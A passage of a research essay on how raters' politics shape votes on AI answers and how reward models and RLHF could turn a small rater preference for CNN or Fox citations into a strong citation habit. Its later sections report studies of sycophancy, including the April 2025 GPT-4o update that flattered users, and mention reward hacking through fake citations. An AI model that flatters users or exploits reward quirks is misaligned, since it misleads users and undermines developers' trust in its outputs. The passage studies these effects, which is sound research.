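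An influential theory predicts that hiring cleverer raters would make the problem worse. Kahan and colleagues proposed in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) that people who are good with numbers use that skill to defend their side's position. They introduced the table task that Stagnaro and colleagues later borrowed. Numerate people read the table better than others when it was about a skin cream, but when the same figures were about gun control, the political divide was widest among the most numerate.

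Stagnaro and colleagues tried to replicate this result with a sample twice as large, but could not. One of the original researchers had confirmed beforehand that their panel was representative enough. Numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, politics made a difference of 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and about 2 points among the rest. This pattern is the opposite of the prediction, though the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant.

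Tappin, Pennycook and Rand had come to a similar conclusion by comparing people's beliefs with a Bayesian standard. In the first of two studies, 501 Americans judged how likely 16 political statements were to be true. After each judgment they saw the word "true" or "false", knowing that the word was right two times in three. Someone who had said 60% and then saw "true" should have moved to 75%. People who did well on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the Bayesian figures, and Tappin and colleagues found little evidence that they were more politically biased.

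In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) gave people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom a difficult news quiz on immigration, climate change, inequality and science (including public health and conspiracy theories). They measured ability with a standard test of visual puzzles and, as a second measure, by education. Overall, people with higher ability were better at telling true news from false, including when the correct answer conflicted with their own views.

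The researchers also measured how much more often people were right when the truth suited their position than when it didn't. Ability made no difference to this gap across all topics combined. On science, however, the gap was larger for more educated people, who held stronger opinions about the topic but did no better on its quiz. People with higher puzzle scores were also more likely to keep a science answer that suited them after a report contradicted it.

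The gap doesn't measure motive alone, because someone who has honestly picked up one-sided information would also do better when the truth is on that side. Whatever the cause of the gap, its link with strong opinions may help explain why Taber and Lodge found more bias among students who knew a lot about politics, since those students were also likely to care about it. A developer choosing raters for questions about vaccines might learn more by asking how strongly they feel about vaccines than by testing their intelligence. Cefala and colleagues also found a larger gap than earlier studies that used easier questions, which suggests that raters will rely on their politics most when an answer is hard to check.

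### What honest disagreement does to ratings

Suppose 100 raters have no political motives. Seventy think it 60% likely that looser gun carry laws increase violence, and thirty think it 40% likely. They compare two well-written answers, one saying the laws increase violence and the other saying they don't, and each rater picks the one they think is more likely to be accurate. The first answer wins 70 to 30. The result would be the same if the two groups' beliefs were 95% and 5%, because a vote doesn't record the voter's confidence. Mild differences in belief can therefore produce as lopsided a vote as strong partisanship would.

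Paying these raters for accuracy or urging them to be fair would change nothing, since they are already giving their best guess. Such remedies can reduce only the disagreement that comes from motives. Whether the raters were biased or reasonable, a reward model trained on their votes would learn to score answers higher for reaching the majority's conclusion, and perhaps for citing outlets that tend to support it.

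Developers should not want raters without prior beliefs. A criminologist who marks down an article for contradicting most of the research is using the expertise she was hired for. Her prior is useful because it rests on good evidence. Updating correctly is not enough, since someone who has read only one side can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still give bad ratings.

Priors and motives are also hard to separate over time, because a belief someone now holds honestly may have come from earlier wishful thinking. In Thaler's data, differences in how people rated party-friendly messages explained 13% of the variation in their initial political beliefs, compared with 7% for age, gender, race, education, income, religion and the politics of their home state combined.

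Honest raters can come to agree if the evidence is strong enough. The sceptic in the table moved from 20% to 37% after hearing from one institute of unknown reliability, and would still vote against the claim. Evidence 20 times more likely to appear if the claim were true than if it were false would move the sceptic to 83% and the believer to nearly 99%, so both would choose the same answer. But the sceptic would have to accept that the evidence was that strong, and the less likely a claim seems to someone, the less they will trust whoever supplies evidence for it.

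## How people's politics affect their ratings of AI answers

In most experiments on partisan judgment, people were asked about news stories, research summaries or experts. Since 2025, a few teams have collected ratings of AI answers, and some also recorded the raters' politics. They found that people clearly prefer answers that take their side, but most also think well of a balanced answer. They learned much less about whether raters care which outlets an answer cites.

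### Approval on 20 divisive issues

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest of these studies, with 208,152 ratings from 7,434 Americans. It tests a rule for choosing politically neutral answers, but the ratings are useful even to readers who reject the rule.

The 20 issues included abortion, gun control, deportation and the death penalty. All were mainly disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, rather than facts, such as whether the climate is changing. For each issue, the researchers took ten questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and others strongly worded toward one side. They then collected eight answers of about 150 words to each question. Five were the ordinary answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama models. GPT also wrote the other three, which were one answer arguing for each side and a balanced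 answer that gave the two sides paragraphs of equal length and ended without choosing between them.

Each participant stated a position on four issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated how much they agreed with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response." The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where each step, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree", is worth 0.25.

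The study grouped participants by their position on each issue. Grouping them by party would have put many on the wrong side, because most gave a mixture of liberal and conservative positions on their four issues. In the table, the conservative side of an issue means everyone who took the more conservative position on it.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
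| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People rated an answer that took their own side about 0.27 higher than one that took the other side, which is roughly one step on the five-point scale. They rated the balanced answer within 0.06 of the one that took their side. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

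The balanced answer did better than research on the hostile media effect would suggest. Participants gave it very low ratings only 4% of the time, compared with 14% for the one-sided answers. If each side had seen it as seriously slanted against them, both should have marked it down heavily. They may not have done so because a chatbot's answer has limited reach, or because most participants weren't activists.

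Someone who opposes a policy can reasonably disapprove of an answer that presents only the case for it, and the researchers had told GPT to state the one-sided arguments as facts and leave out disclaimers. The gap of 0.27 therefore doesn't prove that anyone judged badly, but it does show that a developer would need to know raters' political views to predict their votes on answers. Age, sex, ethnicity and employment made almost no difference to approval, so a pool of raters that matched the population on those characteristics could still have an unrepresentative mix of political views.

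### From average scores to votes

Averaging these approval scores favors balanced answers even when the pool of raters is fairly lopsided. In a pool with 70 people on the liberal side and 30 on the conservative side, the balanced answer would average about 0.69 and the liberal one about 0.67. The liberal answer would score higher only if more than about 78% of the pool were on the liberal side, because it loses far more approval among conservatives than it gains among liberals.

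Preference comparisons might not favor the balanced answer, since a vote doesn't record how strongly someone prefers an answer. In a pool of 70% liberals and 30% conservatives, if every liberal slightly preferred the liberal answer and every conservative strongly preferred the balanced one, the liberal answer would win 70 to 30. The study by Stray and colleagues doesn't show how often this would happen, because each participant saw only one answer on each issue.

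### Where people dislike balance

People approved of the balanced answer less than an answer on their own side. The drop averaged less than 10%, but it was much larger on some issues. It was 26% on abortion among people who wanted it to be illegal in all or most cases, and 14% on moving money from the police to social services among people who supported the idea. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all.

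Some participants said as much, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin." But the balanced answer also covered both sides in the same 150 words, so it gave readers a shorter version of their own side's arguments, and some may have wanted the arguments that were cut. The study didn't include a short one-sided answer, which would have separated these explanations.

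A language model sorted the written comments of people who had strongly disliked an answer. Complaints of false balance, meaning that an answer treated two unequal positions as equal, appeared in 10% of the comments on balanced answers, compared with 6% for ordinary answers and 7% for one-sided ones. Few people strongly disliked the balanced answers, so this amounts to about one complaint for every 250 balanced answers rated, although people who disliked an answer less strongly may have had the same complaint.

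A more common complaint, and one that is harder to justify, was that a balanced answer was one-sided or unbalanced. Of the people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 45% said this, even though the answer gave both sides equal space. This looks like the hostile media effect, but it involves only about 2% of everyone who rated a balanced answer. Some of these complaints may also have been valid, since an answer can give both sides equal space and still argue one side more strongly.

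### Approving of an answer and calling it fair

Participants also rated their agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair." Agreement was lower for balanced answers than for answers on the participant's own side, but only by 2% or less on average, a much smaller drop than for approval. People seem able to separate liking an answer from thinking it fair, at least a little. Asking raters about fairness would therefore give agreeable one-sided answers less of an advantage.

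However, participants rated the balanced answer about as fair as one that left out their opponents altogether. For a developer who wants to reward balance, asking about fairness removes most of the penalty for it but doesn't add a reward. The replies to all seven statements were also correlated, so a person who disapproved of an answer usually thought it less fair as well.

### Seeing a slant and liking it

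Ordinary answers from four of the five models were more popular with liberals than with conservatives. GPT had the largest gap, at 0.12, and Grok had almost none. Grok's answers pleased liberals more on some issues, such as abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives more on others, such as deportation and taxing the wealthy, but these differences largely cancelled out.

This broadly agrees with the earlier study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in most models' answers. That study also hid the models' names, and people compared answers head to head. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), people rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted across 180,126 judgments. Republicans in particular saw less slant in answers from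 models told to be neutral, and users were more satisfied with those answers.

The first study measured whether people perceived slant, and the second measured approval. Democrats in the first study could see that answers leaned left, and liberals in the second approved of such answers more than conservatives did. So a liberal rater may notice the slant and vote for the answer anyway. Teaching raters to recognise slant would not help much if they don't mind it.

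Stray and colleagues' study is good evidence about how people react to an answer's conclusion and arguments, but almost no evidence about how they react to its sources, such as a link to CNN or Fox News. The researchers asked the models for short answers without requesting citations, and they don't report whether any answer included one. Participants mentioned missing evidence or citations in 10–12% of their comments on strongly disliked answers, and complained about biased or unreliable sources in only 1–2%.

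### What voters reward in citations

The best public record of votes on cited answers is *Search Arena*, where users preferred answers with more citations. Miroyan and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for estimating from paired votes how much each feature of an answer affects its chance of winning. The number of citations had a weight of 0.21, compared with 0.33 for the answer's length. At a weight of 0.21, an answer one unit ahead on the study's standardised scale would win about 55% of votes against an otherwise equal rival. Citing Wikipedia had a weight of −0.07, which would reduce an answer's share to about 48%.

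Voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. In many of the irrelevant citations, the page covered a related subject or the answer went slightly beyond what the page said, so a hurried reader who opened the link could easily have thought it supported the claim. Citations that contradicted the claim they were cited for had no significant effect on votes. This is harder to excuse, because a voter who had read those pages should have marked the answer down. However, this analysis covered only a sample of the conversations, so it could have missed a small penalty.

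People who don't read the cited pages may still read the publishers' names. The *Search Arena* data include users' countries but not their politics, so the data can't directly show whether partisans react differently to those names.

### A null result on the politics of sources

In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Kai-Cheng Yang (2025) used the same votes to test whether people preferred answers that cited news outlets of a particular political leaning or quality. Yang kept the 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited at least one news outlet and the voter chose a winner. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets had a significant effect on which answer voters chose. Yang suggests that users may not look closely at sources as long as an answer has some.

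That may be true, but the result is weak evidence about partisan raters. Suppose every voter were a partisan, and 65% of each side preferred the answer that cited their own side's outlet, as the headline experiment by Zoizner and colleagues implies. With equal numbers on each side, the two preferences would cancel, and the analysis would find no preference for either side's outlets. Even if 60% of voters were on one side, that side's outlets would win only 53% of the votes. With 1,534 votes, chance can move an even split by about 2.5 points either way, so this lean would be barely detectable even if every comparison set a left-leaning outlet against a right-leaning one.

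Right-leaning outlets made up only 1.2% of news citations from Perplexity's models, 0.8% from Google's and 0.3% from OpenAI's. If each answer in the 1,534 comparisons cited two news articles, and 1% of those articles came from right-leaning outlets, the analysis would include about 60 right-leaning citations. In 60 votes, chance can move an even split by about 13 points either way, so a preference as large as the 56 to 44 estimated earlier for a mostly Democratic pool could easily go unnoticed.

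Yang's classification of outlets creates a further problem. Each outlet's score depended on whether registered Democrats or Republicans were more likely to share its links on Twitter, and only outlets beyond a threshold counted as left-leaning or right-leaning. By this measure CNN and *The New York Times* are in the centre, although far more Republicans distrust CNN than trust it. A Republican who voted against an answer because it cited CNN would appear in the data as having rejected a centrist source. The left-leaning group included *El País*, *Le Monde* and Know Your Meme, a website about internet jokes, which few voters would associate with the Democrats.

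Most voters also had little reason to think about politics. Only about 19% of *Search Arena*'s users were in the United States, and common subjects included AI models, share prices, diets and which of two fictional characters would win a fight. Someone asking whether to take a vitamin supplement probably doesn't care how the cited newspaper covers elections.

In Yang's 1,534 comparisons, length still had a significant effect, but the number of citations did not, even though it had a clear effect in the full set of votes. This is another sign that these comparisons may be too few or too unusual to show much.

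The null result is some evidence against a strong preference, shared by most users, for or against left-leaning outlets. Those outlets supplied between 15% and 26% of news citations, depending on the company, so such a preference would probably have appeared. The finding on quality is weaker, because roughly 90% or more of news citations came from high-quality outlets and voters rarely had a bad one to reject. Yang therefore gives some reason to doubt that the average user has strong preferences in news sources, but a rater pool could still contain two groups with strong and opposite preferences.

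### Links and party

Li and Aral recorded participants' politics and controlled whether an AI answer had links. Adding links raised trust by only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. The effect was larger among Democrats than among Republicans.

This result is the closest to direct evidence that a rater's politics change the effect of citations, but it has at least two possible explanations. Democrats may give more weight to references in general than Republicans do. Or they may have liked the linked outlets more than Republicans did, in which case links to other outlets could have reversed the pattern. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't vary the linked outlets.

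Their sample closely matched the US population on gender and ethnicity, and roughly on age, but like Clayton and colleagues' sample, it had far more Democrats than Republicans (58% versus 24%, counting people who leaned toward each party). The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Stray and colleagues used the same site and also found too many liberals in their trial runs. They set quotas by ideology, filled the liberal and moderate places within days, and then raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to attract enough conservatives.

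### The name of the AI system

A rater might also judge an answer by which company's model wrote it. A conservative who thinks ChatGPT is "woke" might rate the same text higher if they thought it came from Grok. Stray and colleagues, Westwood and colleagues and *Search Arena* all hid the models' names to prevent this, so their data can't show how large such an effect would be.

Li and Aral showed people identical text labelled either as an AI answer or as an ordinary search result. People trusted the ordinary result 0.04 points more, but this difference was not significant under a stricter statistical test. They were also 0.14 points more willing to share the ordinary result, and that difference remained significant. Republicans trusted the AI answers more than Democrats did. However, the study tested reactions to AI in general, and a person can be comfortable with AI but still dislike a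 particular company's chatbot.

*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) reports another experiment, in which people saw headlines with credibility ratings from either ChatGPT or Ground News, a service that compares how outlets cover a story. Both kinds of rating made headlines seem more accurate. The Ground News rating raised perceived accuracy strongly when a headline suited the reader's politics, but readers discounted it when the headline didn't. ChatGPT's rating seems to have depended less on politics. People may therefore use a familiar institution's approval to confirm what they already like and ignore it otherwise, and raters might treat citations in AI answers the same way. But these participants judged headlines, not AI answers, and the ratings assessed the headlines rather than serving as sources for them.

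People's opinions of an AI company probably matter less in training than in public use. Developers often ask raters to compare two answers from the same model, so a rater's opinion of the company can't favour either one. The answers may still link to different publishers, and a rater's opinion of those publishers could favour one answer.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies changed the outlets cited in an otherwise identical AI answer and then compared Democrats' and Republicans' ratings. No published experiment seems to have done so. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) examined political identity and cited sources together, but it measured which outlets AI agents cite, not people's ratings.

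Researchers could run a label-swap experiment with just the invented pair of concealed-carry answers. They would record each rater's party and views on guns and ask which answer was better. If raters reacted to a small link as strongly as Zoizner and colleagues' participants reacted to a headline's source, 65% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans would choose the CNN version. A few hundred votes would be enough to show that gap clearly.

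Links might well have a much weaker effect. If the figures were 53% and 47%, researchers would need about 1,100 votes from each party to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Search Arena* collected that many votes in just over a week.

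## How a reward model could learn to cite sources its raters like

Raters may prefer answers that cite their own side's outlets, but this changes what an AI system cites only if the reward model learns the preference from their votes and training then teaches the system to cite those outlets. WebGPT, the web-searching system OpenAI built in 2021, is a useful first example because its developers described almost every step of this process.

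### What WebGPT's raters recorded

Nakano and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 a text-based web browser. The model could search with Bing, open pages and copy passages to use as references. It then wrote an answer from those passages.

Comparing two of these answers took a rater about ten minutes. The rater scored how trustworthy each answer's references were, marked how well they supported each claim, compared the answers on narrower points such as coherence, and then said which was more useful overall. For most of the project, raters had to complete every step in only a tenth of the comparisons and could give just the overall judgment in the rest. The researchers tried training the reward model to predict the other ratings as well, but this didn't make it noticeably more accurate, so they used the overall judgments alone.

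The trustworthiness scores therefore never reached the reward model, but a rater's distrust of an outlet could still affect the verdict. The instructions ranked unsupported information as the most important fault, and counted a claim as supported only if it was common knowledge or was backed by a reliable reference. A rater who thought Fox News was unreliable could follow these instructions faithfully and mark down every claim that relied on a Fox article. The reward model could then learn to associate Fox with losing answers, because its input included each page's title, web domain and quoted passage.

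Only 56 contractors took part, and five of them supplied about half the data. Nakano and colleagues do not report the contractors' politics. If five people are drawn at random from an evenly divided population, there is a three in eight chance that at least four will be on the same side, so a pool this concentrated can easily lean one way by accident.

The lean probably mattered little for WebGPT, because about 98% of the comparisons used questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, such as why some words count as rude. But Nakano and colleagues expected their procedure's bias toward references that raters "find convincing" to grow as models became more capable and questions more subjective. They suggested training models to look for evidence both for and against a claim.

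### Citations in newer training methods

Several newer research systems learn to cite without human raters. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write long reports with citations. One language model wrote a rubric for each question, listing what a good answer should contain, and another scored the answers against it.

A separate reward covered citations. Sixty percent of it depended on whether a language model judged that the passage quoted for each claim was relevant and supported the claim. The other 40% depended on whether the citations pointed to passages the system had retrieved. Neither part depended on the publisher, so a passage from CNN should earn as much as the same passage from Fox. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes the same 60–40 split, and *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewards a search agent for facts that its cited pages support and that connect to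 the final answer.

These methods remove raters from one stage of training, but a model can still learn to prefer certain publishers at another. DR Tulu was first trained on about 16,000 example searches. GPT-5 produced many of them, under instructions to prefer authoritative sources, so DR Tulu could have learned GPT-5's judgments about which sources are authoritative. Commercial developers also still collect human preferences, according to documents from Anthropic and Google.

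Reward models can learn preferences about citations in general. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons that 102 researchers made between AI answers to scientific questions. The researchers preferred answers that drew on a wider variety of sources but, unlike the *Search Arena* voters, they preferred fewer citations in total. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. When a reward model judged the answers, the drop was 12.8 points. That model had not been trained on these researchers' votes, so the larger drop doesn't show that training had strengthened their preference.

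*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that a simple preference model favoured the output of fully trained models over that of their unfinished versions, almost entirely because the finished models cited more. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which studied superficial features such as wordiness, found that preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. It suggests that ordinary training magnifies small quirks in the data. A reward model could probably also learn to use a publisher's name, another superficial feature, but these studies did not compare outlets with different politics.

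### From votes to a bonus

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns votes into scores. Each answer gets a score *r*, and the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Conversely, if A wins a share P of the votes, its lead is the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P), which is the log-odds of winning. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until they predict the recorded votes as well as possible.

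Take the two concealed-carry answers again, where A cites CNN, B cites Fox News and nothing else differs. Suppose 70% of the raters favour CNN with strength 1, meaning that for them A has a 1-point lead and wins 73% of the time. The other 30% favour Fox equally strongly, so they choose A 27% of the time. A's overall share is

0.70 × 0.731 + 0.30 × 0.269 = 0.592

A wins about 59% of the comparisons. The natural logarithm of 0.592 / 0.408 is about 0.37, so a reward model that fits these votes scores an answer about 0.37 higher for citing CNN instead of Fox.

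The bonus, like the votes behind it, doesn't show why the raters chose as they did. It would be the same if all the raters mildly preferred CNN, or if they had all noticed that the CNN article was slightly better written.

### From a bonus to a habit

When developers train the answering model to earn high scores, they usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour, partly because the reward model makes mistakes that a heavily trained model would exploit. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Training then tries to maximise

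average reward − c × KL divergence

where the coefficient *c* sets how strong the penalty is. The best possible solution has a simple form. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(reward / c). The odds of citing CNN instead of Fox are therefore multiplied by e^(0.37 / c).

With a coefficient of 0.1, the odds of citing CNN rise about 42-fold, so a model that used to cite each outlet half the time would now cite CNN about 98% of the time.

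| Penalty coefficient | Odds of citing CNN multiplied by | CNN's share, starting from 50% | CNN's share, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 59% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 68% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 6.5 | 87% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 42 | 98% | 82% |

With a penalty coefficient of 1, a model that began by citing CNN 50% of the time ends up citing it as often as the raters chose it. With a weaker penalty, it cites CNN more often than that. Training pushes the model toward whichever answer scores higher, even if the lead is small, and only the penalty limits this. Similarly, a shopkeeper with room for only one newspaper would stock the same one every day if 59% of his customers preferred it.

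Even a weaker preference among raters could have a large effect. The 56–44 vote estimated from Zoizner and colleagues' headline experiment would give a bonus of 0.24. With a coefficient of 0.1, that bonus would raise CNN's share from 50% to 92%.

Keeping the highest-scoring of several answers also magnifies the effect of a bonus for citing a particular source. WebGPT's best version chose from 64 answers. Suppose each answer was equally likely to cite CNN or Fox, and the rest of its score varied along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A bonus of 0.37 for citing CNN would then raise CNN's share from 50% of all answers to about 71% of winning answers. The effect would be larger if the answers differed less in other ways. If they differed only in their source, which real answers don't, the winner would cite CNN unless all 64 cited Fox.

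Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved general versions of these results. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training process described here, and sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They showed that training makes a feature more common when answers with that feature tend to get higher rewards, where the very highest rewards count extra. The size of the change also depends on how much the original model's answers vary. For example, if the original model never cites CNN, there are no answers citing CNN for training to reward.

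They tested this on questions to which they had added a user's mistaken suggestion. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that went along with the mistake scored higher on average. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger batch made agreement with the mistake more common on those questions, but less common on the rest. This is good evidence that optimisation makes whatever a reward model scores highly more common, including accuracy, but applying the finding to the names of news outlets is an inference.

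### What weakens the effect

The 98% figure depends on generous assumptions. The model must have equally good articles from both outlets, the reward model must have measured the bonus correctly, no other reward can interfere, and training must continue until it reaches the best possible solution. The table's 50% starting point is also only illustrative. Most of the models tested in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) already preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets.

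A reward model may be trained on too few relevant votes to measure a bonus of 0.37 accurately. With 100 comparisons between CNN and Fox, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.2. An error that size could hide a real preference. It could also create a false one, because even if raters had no preference, chance could easily give one outlet a bonus of 0.2, which a coefficient of 0.1 would turn into a share of 88%.

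The search engine imposes another limit, because a model can only cite pages it has found. Suppose a search turns up usable articles from both outlets for 20% of questions, from CNN alone for 40%, and from Fox alone for 40%. A model that picks CNN 98% of the time when it has a choice would raise CNN's overall share from 50% to only about 60%. But models like WebGPT write their own search queries, so training could also teach them to search for CNN articles.

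Differences in quality can easily outweigh the bonus. If the answer citing Fox scores 0.5 higher for its other qualities, it still leads by 0.13 after CNN's bonus, and the same training would reduce CNN's share from 50% to 22%.

Many developers also combine several rewards, which can dilute the effect of each. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), the rubric score makes up 70% of the main reward and citations 15%. The citation reward checks whether sources support the claims and doesn't come from raters, but its weight gives a rough idea of how much a rater-trained score might count. If such a score made up 15% of the total, the bonus would shrink to 0.06, and CNN's share would rise from 50% to 64% rather than to 98%.

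Developers can also stop training early. Nakano and colleagues used a KL penalty coefficient of only 0.02 when they trained WebGPT by reinforcement learning. Fully optimizing the reward at that setting would multiply the odds of citing CNN by more than 100 million. They stopped training the largest model after 18 rounds, when its KL divergence had reached about 12 nats. Moving from 50% to 98% CNN takes only about 0.6 nats, so a limit of 12 would not prevent that shift. Early stopping helps mainly because larger differences in reward tend to change the model first, so the source bonus may have had little effect by the time training ends.

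Actual training runs can fall far short of the formula's limit. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Llama model using scores from another language model. The scoring instructions either stressed or played down one of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, that the researchers picked because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. After 10 training steps, the two kinds of copy differed by 0.3 percentage points in how often they agreed with users when they shouldn't have. The gap grew at every reported stage, reaching 3 points (39.9% versus 36.9%) after 1,000 steps. This is amplification, but much slower than the move from 50% to 98% might suggest. The comparison is rough because we don't know how large a bonus the instructions created.

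### When the question reveals the asker's side

If liberal and conservative raters had equally strong preferences, a balanced pool of them would reduce the overall bonus for citing CNN to zero. But a reward model scores an answer together with its question, and the question may reveal the asker's politics, so the model could learn one bonus for questions that sound liberal and another for questions that sound conservative.

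Suppose half the questions about concealed carry are worded like "Why do politicians let people carry hidden guns?" and half like "Why do politicians stop law-abiding people from defending themselves?" Suppose also that 70% of raters favour CNN on the liberal-sounding questions and 70% favour Fox on the conservative-sounding ones. Raters are evenly divided overall, so a reward model that ignored the wording would give neither outlet a bonus. One that used the wording would give CNN a bonus of 0.37 on the liberal-sounding questions and Fox the same bonus on the others. With a coefficient of 0.1, liberal askers would then get CNN, and conservative askers Fox, 98% of the time.

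Each outlet would still receive half the citations overall. An audit that counted citations or used only neutral questions would find nothing wrong. Reweighting the raters by party would not help, because the parties were already equally represented.

A reward model can learn to favor the sources each asker likes only if raters' votes depend on who asked. If developers randomly assigned raters from both sides to every question, and raters followed their own tastes, their preferences would cancel on each question as well as overall. The link between votes and askers is strongest when people judge answers to their own questions, as *Search Arena*'s visitors did. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that collecting votes this way produces more sycophantic models, but did not test it. Raters who didn't ask the question could also create the link by choosing the answer they thought the asker would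 like.

The cues can be subtle. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests whether models respond to partisan terms, loaded premises and user biographies. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates users' stated opinions from labels such as "conservative". Given only a label, a model has to infer the user's opinion before it can agree with it.

Nakano and colleagues ran a small test of whether question wording affected WebGPT's answers. They chose ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and a believing question about each. The believing question about the moon landing was why the government had faked it. Across three model sizes, the believing questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often. But the models' answers contradicted the false beliefs more often than they supported them, and the wording had no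 clear effect on this.

The researchers drew no firm conclusion because they had only 60 questions. They checked the answers' accuracy and position but not which publishers the answers cited. WebGPT's raters mostly judged answers to questions that Reddit users had written, so they had less opportunity than *Search Arena*'s visitors to reward answers that suited their own questions.

A question's wording can affect which sources a system retrieves even without a reward model. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, studied retrievers, the programs that select documents for a search engine or language model. They assembled about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets on each story. They created 3,723 pairs of questions, each pair about the same aspect of the same story. In one pair, one question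 was whether raising the minimum wage would fairly reduce inequality, and the other was whether it would unfairly destroy jobs.

All six retrievers returned a more left-leaning set of articles for the left-leaning questions and a more right-leaning set for the right-leaning ones. The same happened with real questions from Reddit. Most of the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in wording, so shared vocabulary explained only part of it.

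Some of this matching may be useful, since a person who asks about job losses may need articles on that subject. But an assistant could also give partisans sources that suit their views before any rater had influenced it. If a reward model then favoured those sources too, the effects could add up. Tang and colleagues measured which articles the retrievers returned, not which ones a language model then cited.

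### Evidence from sycophancy and personalisation

Feedback from users has already pushed a widely used model toward sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

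The episode shows that a new reward can change a model's behavior by weakening the effect of an old one, and that developers can miss the change. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. This explanation of the causes is OpenAI's early assessment, and it is tentative because the company had changed several things at once.

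Human preference votes only weakly support the usual explanation for sycophancy, that raters reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to score how much answers in three large human preference datasets agreed with a claim the user had made. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Preference data | Who chose between answers | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
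|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers, as if the request were their own | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Raters from five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Raters often preferred agreement when the user was right, which is what developers want. The most worrying figure comes from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. That fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, although the three collections also differ in their questions, models and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a reward model could learn to favour agreement in general from examples where it was justified. Similarly, if raters rewarded an outlet for its good articles, the reward model might favour its bad ones too.

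Information about the user has a clearer effect. The same researchers gave 14 models a message designed to invite undeserved agreement, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the user. A profile that matched the message increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were probably responding to the fit between the profile and the message. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

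Other results are similar, with exceptions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored user profiles were associated with more agreement in some models, but not in GPT 5.1. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes an experiment in which models became less liberal when the prompt identified the user as a conservative.

An assistant that adapts its opinions to a user might adapt its sources too. It could predict that a conservative will be happier with a Fox article, or it could adopt a conservative position and then look for articles that support it. Both possibilities are guesses, because these studies measured agreement and political positions, not citations. The profile experiments also don't show that raters caused the behaviour, since a model could have learned from ordinary text how people adjust what they say to their audience.

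### Models trained on partisan feedback

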